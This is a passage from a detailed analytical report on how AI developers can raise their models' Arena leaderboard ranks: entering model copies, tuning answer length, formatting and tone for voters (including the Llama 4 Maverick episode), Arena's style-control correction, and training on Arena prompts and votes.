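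The method cannot remove the new-competitor effect, so the guarantee is approximate. With enough models and votes, a developer who enters each distinct model once could gain only a very small amount by choosing entries differently. In the simulations, the average gain from cloning fell to about zero, even in rankings with few votes, though a few models in crowded parts of the ranking still gained up to about two places.

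The developers' lists can also make the ranking more accurate, because a developer often knows which of its models is better. If a small model's fitted score is 1,495 and the same developer's larger, truly better model has 1,490, the method lowers the small model to 1,490. Hays and colleagues prove that when every list is correct, the method never increases the largest error in any score. In their simulations, the corrected rankings were closer to the true order on all six leaderboards, often by dozens of swaps between neighbouring models. They remained closer when the lists contained moderate errors, and the advantage disappeared only when the errors amounted to roughly as many swaps as there were models.

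The method can still underrate some models, even though its largest error is limited. If a developer has six equally good models with 3,000 votes each, the last on its list gets the lowest of six uncertain scores, which is about 8 points too low on average. A developer with many similar models would have some of them underrated in this way even if all of them were useful to someone.

### When developers would misrank their own models

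Because developers care about several rankings, they may have a reason to list their models in a false order. Suppose a developer has a closed model with a true score of 1,455 and an open-weight model with a true score of 1,450. Neither can win overall, but the open-weight model could top the open-weight ranking. If the developer lists the closed model first, as it should, and that model gets an unlucky score of 1,440, the open-weight model's score would also drop to 1,440. Listing the open-weight model first avoids this risk, but the closed model's score then can't exceed the open-weight model's.

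With enough votes, this kind of bad luck becomes so unlikely that a false list gains almost nothing. But Hays and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hardly needed once a ranking has that many votes. A false or mistaken list also does lasting damage, because the basic method keeps applying it no matter how many votes come in.

They therefore propose two variants. One applies the developer's order only to models whose confidence intervals overlap. Once there are enough votes to separate two models clearly, their order depends only on the votes, so the ranking eventually becomes correct whatever developers submit. The protection against clones is slightly weaker, because the intervals occasionally miss the true scores.

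The other variant corrects the scores separately within each ranking. The closed model does not appear in the open-weight ranking, so it cannot pull the open-weight model down there. A developer that enters one copy of each model then does best by submitting its true order, even with few votes. The site has to publish every such ranking itself, though, because the correction does not work if users filter the overall list for open-weight models themselves. Two models can also appear in a different order in different rankings, which may confuse readers.

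A developer may not know which of its models is better. Private testing can help, provided Arena discards the test votes, because comparing a few models with each other takes far fewer votes than ranking them against the whole field.

The harder problem is that the proofs assume developers enter all their models at once and submit a list before anyone votes, but Arena accepts new models all year. A developer could enter a copy, watch its score, and if it was disappointing, enter another copy at the top of the list, repeating this until one did well. Forbidding developers to place new models above old ones would stop this, but then even a better model could never score higher than its predecessor. Hays and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

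### Adding copies of other models

A developer might also gain from entering copies of a different model, if its own model beats that model more often than rival models do. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) call this *strategic nomination* and also show that dishonest voting by outsiders can move models up the ranking.

Researchers tested strategic nomination on a public Arena dataset with 55 models and about 100,000 votes. For each model they wanted to lift, they searched for the other model whose copies would help it most. They added up to ten copies, gave each the same battle results as the original, and refitted the scores. Most models rose between one and seven places. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to fourth. Models just below a cluster of slightly stronger ones were easiest to lift.

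The explanation comes from the *Borda count*, a voting method in which each voter ranks all the candidates and a candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below it. Ordering candidates by their total points is the same as ordering them by how often voters prefer them to a randomly chosen opponent, which in Arena's terms is their average win rate.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks models in the same order as the Borda count if every pair of models meets equally often. This follows because the plain fit matches each model's predicted wins to its actual wins. When all models face the same opponents equally often, a model with a higher strength has more predicted wins, so it also has more actual wins. Arena does not pair its models equally often, so the two orders match only approximately there.

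The Borda count depends on which candidates take part. Suppose model B beats model A in 60% of their battles. A beats a third model, C, 75% of the time, while B beats C only 60% of the time. Two copies of C split their battles evenly. The table shows each model's average win rate.

| Model | With one copy of C | With two copies of C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 57.5% | 63.3% |
| B | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| C | 32.5% | 38.3% |

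A second copy of C puts A ahead of B, although no voter's opinion has changed and most voters still prefer B to A.

This cannot happen if the votes follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and there are enough of them. Given B's record against A and A's record against C, the formula predicts that B will beat C about 82% of the time. The ranking can change because B wins much less often than that. C may be strong at one kind of task where B is weak, or voters may have different tastes. Hays and colleagues' clones benefit from random errors, which shrink as votes accumulate, but an advantage from a mismatch between the formula and the votes remains however many votes Arena collects.

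Part of the gain that Fleisig and colleagues measured is probably luck too. Their dataset averages fewer than 70 votes per pair of models, so a typical win rate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The search favours models whose recorded results happen to help the target, and each added copy repeats those results exactly. A real copy would have new battles, which would often help the target less. Fifteen places is therefore better read as an upper limit for this dataset than as a forecast.

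The effect of entering copies also depends on how many models are ranked. Ten copies equalled 18% of the 55 models in the dataset. A developer would need about 78 copies to reach the same proportion of the 427 models in Arena's text ranking of November 2026. Arena's smaller, specialised rankings are easier to target because they require fewer copies.

Ordinary entries have similar effects without anyone planning them. When Fleisig and colleagues removed one developer's whole family of models from the data, some of the remaining models moved by one to four places relative to each other. Claude models had the most influence, probably because one of them was in more battles than any other model. Removing the same number of battles at random reproduced some of these shifts but not all.

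Fleisig and colleagues suggest limiting how many similar models a developer can submit at once. They also tested a scoring change taken from a variant of the Borda count used in Nauru's elections. It gives a win less weight if the winning model has a poor overall record, so weak models have less influence on the scores. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how strongly the change applies.

| Strength of reweighting | Average best gain from added copies (places) | Largest gain (places) | Pairs of models in the same order as in the ordinary ranking |
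|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary ranking) | 2.74 | 15 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2.63 | 10 | 99% |
| 0.75 | 2.81 | 8 | 97% |
| 1 | 4.39 | 12 | 93% |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer a reweighting strength of 0.75, which nearly halves the largest gain but hardly changes the average gain. At full strength, the average gain grows considerably. The reweighting mainly prevents the extreme cases, and a developer could still gain two or three places.

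### What developers actually do

Neither group of researchers found a developer entering copies to raise its rank. Hays and colleagues simulated what would happen if one did, and Fleisig and colleagues chose not to try their method on a live ranking for ethical reasons. The simulations also leave out the drawbacks of copying. Under Arena's rules, a developer would have to keep every copy publicly available for at least 30 days after launch. Customers and competitors might notice that two products give the same answers.

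Arena's policy of April 2026 has no rule against listing near-identical public models, but it lets Arena retire a model when a newer one in the same series appears. Arena already lists some models more than once. In June 2026 it added Claude Opus 4.8 with and without extended thinking, and in July it added Claude Opus 5 to its text ranking at two levels of reasoning effort, "high" and "max". These entries are openly labelled, and users have good reason to compare them, since more reasoning usually costs more and takes longer. But if voters like both settings about equally, the developer gets two chances at a high rank.

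Frequent releases have the same effect. Anthropic had six models in the top ten of the text ranking on 22 November 2026, within 6 points of each other. They are different models from successive releases, so merging duplicates would not affect them, but You-Rank-We-Rank would.

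## Tuning length, formatting and tone to win votes

Besides entering copies of a model, a developer can change the model's answers, and their style is easier to change than their content. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg. One model answers that a soft yolk takes six minutes and a hard one nine. Another opens by calling this a great question, puts the same two times in a bulleted list under a heading, adds a paragraph about using a timer, and ends with an emoji and an offer of further help. The second answer adds almost no information about boiling eggs, but a voter who sees the two side by side may well prefer it.

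Developers set a model's length, formatting and tone in post-training. They usually start by training the model on example conversations in the style they want. They then collect comparisons between pairs of answers, from people or from another model, and train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. The model learns to write longer answers on every subject if longer ones tend to win, and to state as fact what it used to call likely if hedged ones tend to lose. Most of a model's knowledge comes from earlier training on large text collections, so post-training can change its style without adding or correcting any facts. Developers can also turn headings and lists on or off without training, by putting a standing instruction at the start of every conversation.

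A voter can see at a glance which of two answers is longer, tidier or friendlier. Checking which one is right takes much more work, and Arena acknowledged in July 2026 that votes may not always reflect correctness for that reason. A voter can also skim both answers and reward the one that seems to have taken more effort, while someone who asks a chatbot twenty questions a day at work has to read every extra paragraph. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave raters answers with deliberate flaws. The raters scored answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

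### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, in *The Llama 4 herd* on 5 April 2025. In a statement quoted by Willison, Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, praised the model's performance for its price, citing as evidence the Arena score of 1,417 earned by "an experimental chat version". That score put Meta second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama 4 is a technical triumph and a strategic stumble*.

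The experimental version differed from the model that people could download. Interconnects' *Llama 4* reported that many users noticed Maverick behaving very differently on Arena than elsewhere, even when they used the instructions Meta recommended. Meta had disclosed the difference only in passing. Its label for the Arena entry described a model optimised for "conversationality", according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. A customer who skimmed the announcement would have connected the downloadable model's price with the experimental version's score.

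Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, which show longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Arena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena also added the downloadable version to the site. The Decoder reported that the downloadable version ranked 32nd by 12 April, and AINews noted that it trailed several older rivals, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

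Voters did like the experimental version, and luck in private testing explains little of the difference. If each of the 27 private variants that Singh and colleagues counted received 3,000 votes, choosing the luckiest would add only about 13 points. In the example results that LMArena published with its ranking code, the experimental version is 4 points behind a preview of Grok 3 and 6 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

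The released model also seems to have done worse with voters than its abilities would suggest. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models the research group was tracking at the time, on an index that combines many fixed tests. Arena covers a different set of models, so the ranks are only roughly comparable. But 15th falls between the two versions' places on Arena, as one would expect if voters liked one version's manner and disliked the other's. Meta has not published how it trained the experimental version, so some of that version's advantage may have come from better content.

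Meta responded that it experiments with many variants and that this one was optimised for chat. An executive also denied that the company had manipulated Llama 4's benchmark scores, according to Neowin. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was also criticising Meta's management, but his claim about different models matches what Meta disclosed at the launch.

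Arena changed its policy in response and now requires the tested and released models to be identical, which prevents a repeat of the Maverick case in its original form. A developer can still tune a model for voters as heavily as it likes, but it must release that same model, so customers get the traits voters liked, such as emoticons.

### Subtracting style from the scores

Arena already had a partial remedy for this kind of tuning. In August 2024 many users were puzzled that GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked so high and that Anthropic's Claude models ranked so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced *style control*, which estimates how much length and formatting sway votes and removes that part from the scores. It does this by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

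P(left beats right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_left − R_right + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

R_left and R_right are the strengths of the two models, as before. Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature, and its coefficient γ gives the effect of that difference on the vote. The four features are length in tokens (words or parts of words) and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and list items. If every γ were zero, this would be the ordinary formula.

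For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers by their sum:

(left − right) / (left + right)

LMSYS then rescales the result so that one unit is one standard deviation, which makes the coefficients comparable. Because the division makes the length difference relative, a 40-token answer counts as much longer than a 20-token one, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens count as nearly equal. AlpacaEval, a ranking in which an AI model does the judging, uses the plain difference in length and limits the influence of extreme values. The choice matters for long answers, because LMSYS's formula treats 2,000 tokens against 1,000 as the same difference as 40 against 20.

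The fit chooses the strengths and the coefficients together, so that the recorded votes are as probable as possible. The strengths already account for how often each model wins on average. The coefficients therefore depend mainly on variation in a model's own answers, that is, on whether it wins more often in battles where its answer happens to be longer than its opponent's. LMSYS published these values:

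| Feature | All four features in the fit | Formatting only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold phrases | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

Length matters far more than formatting. One unit of extra length is worth about 43 Arena points, while one unit of all three kinds of formatting together is worth about 13 (multiplying a coefficient by 173.7 converts it to Arena points). When the fit leaves out length, the coefficient for lists more than triples, because longer answers tend to contain more list items and the coefficient then includes some of the effect of length.

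Suppose that in one battle the model on the left is truly stronger by 20 Arena points, or 0.115 on the formula's scale. Suppose also that one standard deviation is 0.25 for the length ratio and 0.5 for each formatting ratio.

| Feature | Left answer | Right answer | Ratio | z | Coefficient × z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 300 | 500 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.249 |
| List items | 3 | 9 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.031 |
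| Headings | 1 | 3 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.024 |
| Bold phrases | 2 | 6 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.019 |

The style terms add up to −0.323, or 56 points in favour of the right-hand answer. The total is 0.115 − 0.323 = −0.208, which gives the stronger model a 45% chance of winning. If both answers had the same style, its chance would be 53%. If the two models differed like this in every battle, the ordinary ranking would put the weaker model 36 points ahead, while the style-controlled ranking would put it 20 points behind.

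The next table shows how the correction affected some models in the overall ranking of August 2024. Models share a rank if the votes did not show which was better.

| Model | Ordinary rank | After removing length | After removing formatting | After removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
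| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

After correcting for style, four models that had shared sixth place ranked between fourth and 18th. The two small ones fell, which fits the suspicion that their developers had used an appealing style to make up for weaker content. On difficult prompts, the correction moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second to a tie for first and Claude 3 Opus from 14th to seventh, while GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to 11th. The leader kept its position, so style alone did not explain its lead.

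### Tone and emoji

The 2024 correction did not cover warmth, and by the spring of 2025 newer models seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added tone and the number of emoji to the regression. To measure tone, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, sort each model's side of the conversation into one of five categories, from very negative to very positive, ignoring the user's messages. The right-hand column converts their coefficients to Arena points.

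| Feature | Coefficient | Arena points per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | 41 |
| Headings | 0.0290 | 5 |
| List items | 0.0201 | 3 |
| Bold phrases | 0.0135 | 2 |
| Emoji | −0.0039 | −1 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 5 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 3 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −4 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −7 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | −1 |

Emoji by themselves had almost no effect on votes. People mocked the experimental Maverick most for its emoji, but the length and cheerfulness of its answers probably won it more votes than the emoji did. Adjusting the ranking for style and tone together lowered the experimental Maverick and Grok 3 and raised Claude 3.7, which wrote more plainly.

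Chen and colleagues also counted how often answers in each tone beat answers in the others. Very positive answers won 64% of their battles against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. The researchers attribute this to users who ask a chatbot to insult them and are pleased when it does.

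These win rates exaggerate what a developer could gain by changing tone alone. A 64% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 100 points, far more than the coefficients for tone suggest. The raw rates don't control for which model wrote each answer or how long it was. If newer models are both warmer and more capable, warm answers will win more often even if voters don't care about warmth.

### What Arena corrects for now

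Style control began as an option that readers could switch on, but it appears to have become the default for text by August 2025. On 26 August, Arena recorded that it was returning the ranking for models with web search to the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, because style affected votes differently there. This change would have been unnecessary if the ordinary fit had been the default. In 2026, andreferretti, a user of the data-sharing site Hugging Face, complained in *Text style control is out of sync* that a model in the top ten on Arena's website was missing from its style-controlled text data. An Arena employee replied by updating the data. The text ranking of November 2026 is therefore probably style-controlled.

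Chen and colleagues announced in April 2025 that sentiment control, which adjusts scores for tone, would soon apply to all categories of the leaderboard. Arena's changelog from July 2025 to October 2026 does not mention it, although it lists other corrections to how scores are calculated. Unless Arena added sentiment control without announcing it, a developer can still win votes by giving a model a warmer tone, and the published score is not adjusted for this.

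Correcting for more features would help only up to a point. LMSYS noted in 2024 that the formula can include any measurable feature, such as words typical of refusals or features that another AI model extracts from the text. But Arena has to identify a feature before it can correct for it, and by then developers may have been using it for months. Neither published fit includes how confident an answer sounds, how much it flatters the user, or whether it ends by offering more help.

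### How far style moves a vote

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) suggests that the effect of length is not limited to Arena's visitors or to 2024. It describes a rival leaderboard run by Scale AI, a data-labelling company, which asks verified account holders to compare two answers in the middle of a real conversation with a model they chose. An answer that was 2,000 tokens shorter than its opponent won only 20% of the time, while one that was 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These are raw win rates, though, and some of the wordiest models were also among the best, so part of the difference may reflect quality rather than length.

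Scale AI adjusts its rankings for length, formatting and loading time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes long answers, ranked first without adjustment and fourth after the adjustment for length. Formatting mattered most for OpenAI's o3, which often answered in plain text. Adjusting for formatting alone moved it from ninth to fifth. The model's reasoning was the same in both rankings, and an instruction to use headings and lists might have gained it some of those places.

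Liu (2026) analysed 140,000 text battles from Arena to find out whether the leaderboard is "just a style test". Word count was the style feature that mattered most, and bullet points had a slightly negative effect. Given one battle that the left-hand answer won and one that it lost, a prediction from style alone would tell which was which about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Style explained only about 4% of the variation in votes, so single votes depend mostly on the content of the answers or on chance.

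Small influences on votes can change a ranking as close as Arena's. At the 2024 rate, a model would gain 26 points if its answers were only 0.6 standard deviations longer than its opponents'. That is the whole gap between first and tenth place in November 2026. Style control is meant to remove this advantage, but errors in it can also change the ranking. If the coefficient for length were too high by 0.05, a model whose answers are one unit longer than its opponents' would lose about 9 points it deserved, enough to move the fifth-placed model in the November ranking down to tenth or lower.

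It is harder to tell how the coefficients are changing. Between August 2024 and April 2025, the length coefficient fell from 0.249 to 0.238 and the list coefficient from 0.031 to 0.020, but the second fit contained more features, which could account for differences this small. Liu's negative result for bullet points may mean that voters have grown tired of them, or only that Liu measured the other features differently. Chen and colleagues remarked that recent models were more expressive but did not measure a trend.

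Voters' sensitivity to length could change even if the length coefficient stayed constant. LMSYS measures features in standard deviations, so if developers all moved towards the same length, one unit would represent a smaller difference in tokens. The same coefficient would then mean that voters had become more sensitive to a given difference in length. A single coefficient for all votes also averages old and new preferences, so it changes more slowly than the preferences do.

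### When style is part of the answer

LMSYS warned in 2024 that its estimates were observational and that longer answers may win partly because they are better. It gave the example of a reasoning problem, where a model that writes out the steps produces a longer answer and is also more likely to get the problem right. The regression cannot separate the two effects, so its estimate for length includes both. LMSYS planned randomised trials to measure the effect of length and formatting directly, but eight months later Chen and colleagues still described their own analysis as observational.

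This affects what a developer gains from changing its model. Suppose that one unit of length has a coefficient of 0.25, with 0.15 coming from the appeal of length itself and 0.10 from the useful detail that longer answers usually include. A single developer's changes are too small to alter the coefficient.

| Change to every answer | Effect on votes (points) | Correction (points) | Change in the style-controlled score |
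|---|---|---|---|
| Adding one unit of padding | +26 | −43 | −17 |
| Adding one unit of length with the usual amount of useful detail | +43 | −43 | 0 |
| Cutting one unit of padding | −26 | +43 | +17 |

Padding no longer raises the score, and cutting it does, which is an improvement on the ordinary ranking. But useful detail also goes unrewarded unless it is more useful than usual for its length. How serious this is depends on how much of the 0.25 comes from useful detail, which nobody knows without the trials.

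Scale AI's adjustment for loading time is a clearer example of this difficulty. Its users preferred answers that took longer to appear, and Scale AI suggests that they may take a delay as a sign of careful thought. Another explanation is that models that reason longer before answering give better answers to hard questions. In Scale AI's own data, the versions of Claude with extended thinking beat the ordinary versions on harder prompts. The adjustment moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh, and probably removed some of the credit it had earned for better answers.

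A single coefficient also applies equally to all requests, though a table is more useful for comparing five phone contracts than in a condolence letter. Arena found that style has a different effect in search, which shows that the effect depends on the task. It may well vary as much between coding and conversation within the text ranking.

In July 2026 Arena defended the influence of style on votes. "Rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", it wrote, because a chatbot has to communicate well, which includes formatting and prose. Its main concern was that a stylish answer can hide plain errors. Arena said its new optional ranking, which counts false claims as well as votes, measures those errors directly instead of using style as a stand-in.

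The argument is sound for errors, and it fits o3, whose unformatted answers were harder to read. It doesn't cover an answer that is accurate but twice as long as necessary. Such an answer has no false claims to count, so of Arena's two corrections, only style control reduces the developer's gain from it.

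## Training on the leaderboard's own prompts and votes

Besides learning which length and tone voters like, a developer can collect training data from Arena. It receives a real user's prompt from every battle its models enter, and for some battles it can also get the opposing model's answer and the vote.

### What a developer receives

Most proprietary models run on their developers' own servers. Arena sends each prompt to those servers through an API, so the developer can keep every prompt its models receive. The developer also receives the user's follow-up messages, which can show what was wrong with the first answer. These requests do not include the other model's answer or the user's vote.

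Developers get the votes from Arena, in the 20% sample it shares on request. According to Singh and colleagues, a developer whose model ran on another company's servers, as open-weight models often do, had only this sample and the data Arena published. The published datasets contain the prompts, both answers and the votes, but cover a small part of the total.

Private testing gives developers training data as well as scores, because developers that enter more models collect more prompts. When the researchers went from one Cohere variant on Arena to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

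Singh and colleagues estimated how much of Arena's data each group of developers could have collected between January 2024 and early 2025:

| Group | Share of Arena's data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| All proprietary models | 61.4% |
| 83 open-weight models | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had 62.8% of the data, 68 times the combined share of the Allen Institute for AI, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley, which was less than 1%. The gap per model is much narrower. Open-weight models had an average of 0.4% of the data each, and fully open-source models had 0.2%. If the other 119 of the 243 models in the audit were proprietary, they averaged about 0.5% each. Much of the large companies' advantage therefore comes from having many models on the site.

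The table also understates how many prompts the largest developers saw. Its percentages are shares of the places in battles, and each battle has two places, so a developer that fills 20% of the places may have seen the prompts from up to 40% of all battles.

The estimates cover only developers' access to the data. Singh and colleagues think developers probably do train on it because so much depends on a high rank, but they have no direct evidence that any particular company did. They also point out that a developer can benefit without training on Arena prompts. It can use the mix of topics to decide how much of each kind of data to include in training, or have a model write new examples that resemble a small sample of Arena's prompts.

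### How often prompts repeat

Old prompts are most useful to a developer if new ones resemble them. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere's models received from Arena between November 2024 and April 2025. They counted two prompts as duplicates if their wording was identical or their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) were almost the same. Removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by 20% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025.

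Many of these duplicates fall within a single month, which leaves a developer little time to train on them. Prompts that repeat from one month to the next are more useful to a developer but less common. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% including near-duplicates.

Suppose a developer has already seen 9% of next month's prompts, and preparing for them raises its model's win rate on those prompts from 50% to 70%. The model's overall win rate then rises by 1.8 percentage points, or about 13 Arena points. The true advantage is probably smaller, because Arena removes duplicate prompts, among other safeguards.

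Arena has replied that most prompts are new each day. This is compatible with the figures from Cohere's logs, but new prompts can still resemble earlier ones. For example, one popular test question is how many r's there are in "strawberry". A model trained on that question will probably also do well when a visitor asks about "raspberry", even though the prompt is new.

### Training on the prompts

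The simpler way to use the data is *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the model on example conversations and is usually the first step of post-training. The example answers can be winning answers from past battles, or they can come from a stronger model or paid writers.

To test how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter base model that Cohere uses for its Command models. The runs differed only in the share of training data that came from Arena battles: none, 30% or 70%. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instruction-following, mathematics, code and multilingual examples. Each run used about 166,000 examples, in 1,300 steps of 128, and the researchers did not tune the training settings.

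They then tested the three models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts that Arena selected from its users' requests. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model of similar size, and picked the winners. The researchers also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of academic and professional subjects.

| Arena data in the mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
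|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate against the same opponent more than doubled, from 23.5% to 49.9%, a gain of about 200 points on Arena's scale. Three quarters of that gain came from raising Arena data to 30% of the training mix. This took about 50,000 examples, fewer than Arena has published, so a small developer could get a good part of the benefit from public data. Singh and colleagues believe that some companies have five to ten times as much Arena data as the study used. The extra data might help further, but the smaller gain from the second increase suggests diminishing returns.

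These judgements come from a model, so they are only indirect evidence about human votes. ArenaHard's ranking of models in general has a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a model trained to resemble Arena's data might still gain less with voters than with GPT-4o. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. OpenAI's models took part in more Arena battles than any other developer's, so if the training examples included their answers, the fine-tuned models may have learned to write more like GPT-4o.

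Singh and colleagues conclude from the MMLU scores that the gains are highly specific to Arena, but the evidence for this is weak. The model trained on 70% Arena data scored only 0.6 percentage points below the one trained on none, a difference small enough to be chance on a test of about 14,000 questions. The model trained on 30% Arena data lost 2.1 points, but if Arena data were harming the models' knowledge, the 70% model should have lost more.

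MMLU is also a multiple-choice test, so it doesn't measure most of the benefits that training on people's prompts could bring, such as writing a clearer letter or following a complicated request more closely. The experiment shows that Arena data is very useful for requests like Arena's but does nothing for exam knowledge. Requests from other people, such as a company's customers, would have been a better test of whether the models had improved more generally.

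### Training on the votes

Fine-tuning trains a model on good answers, but votes also record which answers voters judged worse. To use this information, a developer first trains a *reward model*, a second model that takes a prompt x and an answer y and outputs a score r(x, y). The developer fits these scores to the votes with the Bradley-Terry formula, replacing the two models' strengths with the two answers' scores. The reward model can then score any answer, including answers that no voter has seen.

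Arena has trained reward models on millions of its own votes and uses them for AutoEval, a service that estimates a new model's score before enough people have voted. AutoEval has the new model answer prompts from past battles, compares its answers with existing ones, and combines these simulated votes with real votes for other models. Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on all models released later. The estimated scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the live scores. When two models' scores were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval picked the higher-scoring one over 90% of the time.

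A developer with a reward model this accurate could privately compare hundreds of variants without any voters, and Arena's limits on private testing would not affect those comparisons. Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist models from a large pool. A reward model trained only on the public votes would be less accurate.

The developer can also train its model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. It usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, with a strength β. If training works perfectly, the new probability of each answer is

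new(y) = old(y) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. With a small β, training can turn a slight preference into a nearly fixed habit. Suppose a model pads 10% of its answers, and the reward for a padded answer is 0.25 higher, which means that 56% of voters prefer it.

| Penalty strength β | Padded answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 58% |
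| 0.05 | 94% |

At the lowest penalty, the model pads almost every answer, even though 44% of voters prefer answers without padding. If voters instead slightly prefer answers that work, the same process makes the model much more reliable.

Strong optimisation also finds answers that the reward model overrates, and these may do badly with real voters. AutoEval's 0.98 correlation describes models in ordinary use of the service, so it could fall if developers trained against the reward model. Voters' preferences change too. Arena names this as a difficulty and uses recent votes along with older ones to keep up.

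### From open model to second place

Arena has tried this kind of training on image models. On 2 October 2026, it reported combining five million of its votes with rubric rewards, which score an image against written criteria. The training moved FLUX.2-dev, an open-weight model from Black Forest Labs, to second place in the live text-to-image ranking. Ideogram 4, another open-weight model, passed every open-source model publicly listed there.

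Less than two months earlier, Microsoft AI had made second place in this ranking the headline of a product launch, *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026). A rival ranking, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, placed the ordinary FLUX.2-dev around 41st and the higher-quality setting of Ideogram 4.0 around 35th. The two sites have different voters, so this comparison gives only a rough idea of how far the training moved the models.

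This is stronger evidence than the ArenaHard experiment, because people voted on the new images. It also shows that a developer can reach a top rank by post-training an existing open model, if it has enough votes to train on. Arena can use five million votes, far more than it has released for text.

Part of the gain probably comes from serving users better. The people who voted on the new images had typed the requests themselves, and written criteria can require an image to contain what the user asked for. Arena's votes also seem to reflect preferences that other people share. Arena's image reward model, trained on over three million pairs, beat the next-best model of its type by more than nine points on a test that Meta designed.

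Another part may be fit to these particular voters and prompts. A developer or an outside researcher could separate the two by having the trained model compete with its own original version, and changing one condition at a time:

| Who judges | Whose requests | What a smaller lead than on Arena would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Arena's voters | People outside Arena | The model has adapted to Arena's prompts |
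| Other people | Arena's visitors | The model has adapted to Arena's voters |
| Designers who have to use the images | Their own clients | Voters reward what looks good at first sight |

If the trained version led the original by 80 points on Arena and by 50 among the designers, 50 points of the gain would be useful to the designers and the other 30 would depend on the conditions on Arena. Even a 20-point lead, which means winning about 53% of comparisons, needs only about 1,200 comparisons at that win rate for a 95% confidence interval to exclude an even split.

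Entering both trained models on Artificial Analysis would be an easy first step, since their ordinary versions are already there. But only the third comparison in the table would reveal tastes that both groups of voters share, such as a liking for dramatic lighting that a customer would find out of place in a product photo.

Training every competing model on the same Arena data before scoring would show how much of one developer's lead comes from better access to that data.

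### What the mix of prompts makes worth improving

Common requests count for more in Arena's overall score. For closely matched models, a gain in one category raises the overall score by roughly that gain times the category's share of votes. Coding made up 19% of Arena's early votes, so a 50-point gain in coding would add 9 to 10 points overall, enough to move the model ranked tenth in November 2026 up to fifth. The same gain in a category with 1% of the votes would add half a point.

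The effect on how a developer divides its effort can be even larger. Suppose the gain in each category grows with the square root of the effort put into it, so early work adds more than later work. To get the highest overall score from a fixed amount of effort, the developer should divide it in proportion to the square of each category's share. A category that is twice as common then gets four times the effort and improves twice as much.

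In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) show that when many prompts test the same skill, that skill weighs more in ratings of the kind Arena uses, whether someone added the prompts on purpose or they accumulated by accident. They warn that such ratings can reinforce biases in the data. Developers may specialise in the overrepresented skills, and a ranking based on the same prompts would make this look like general progress.

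Fleisig and colleagues show that changing the mix of battles can raise a model's rank without any change to the model or the voters. They choose the language in which a model ranks highest and add copies of battles in that language, up to about a tenth of their dataset.

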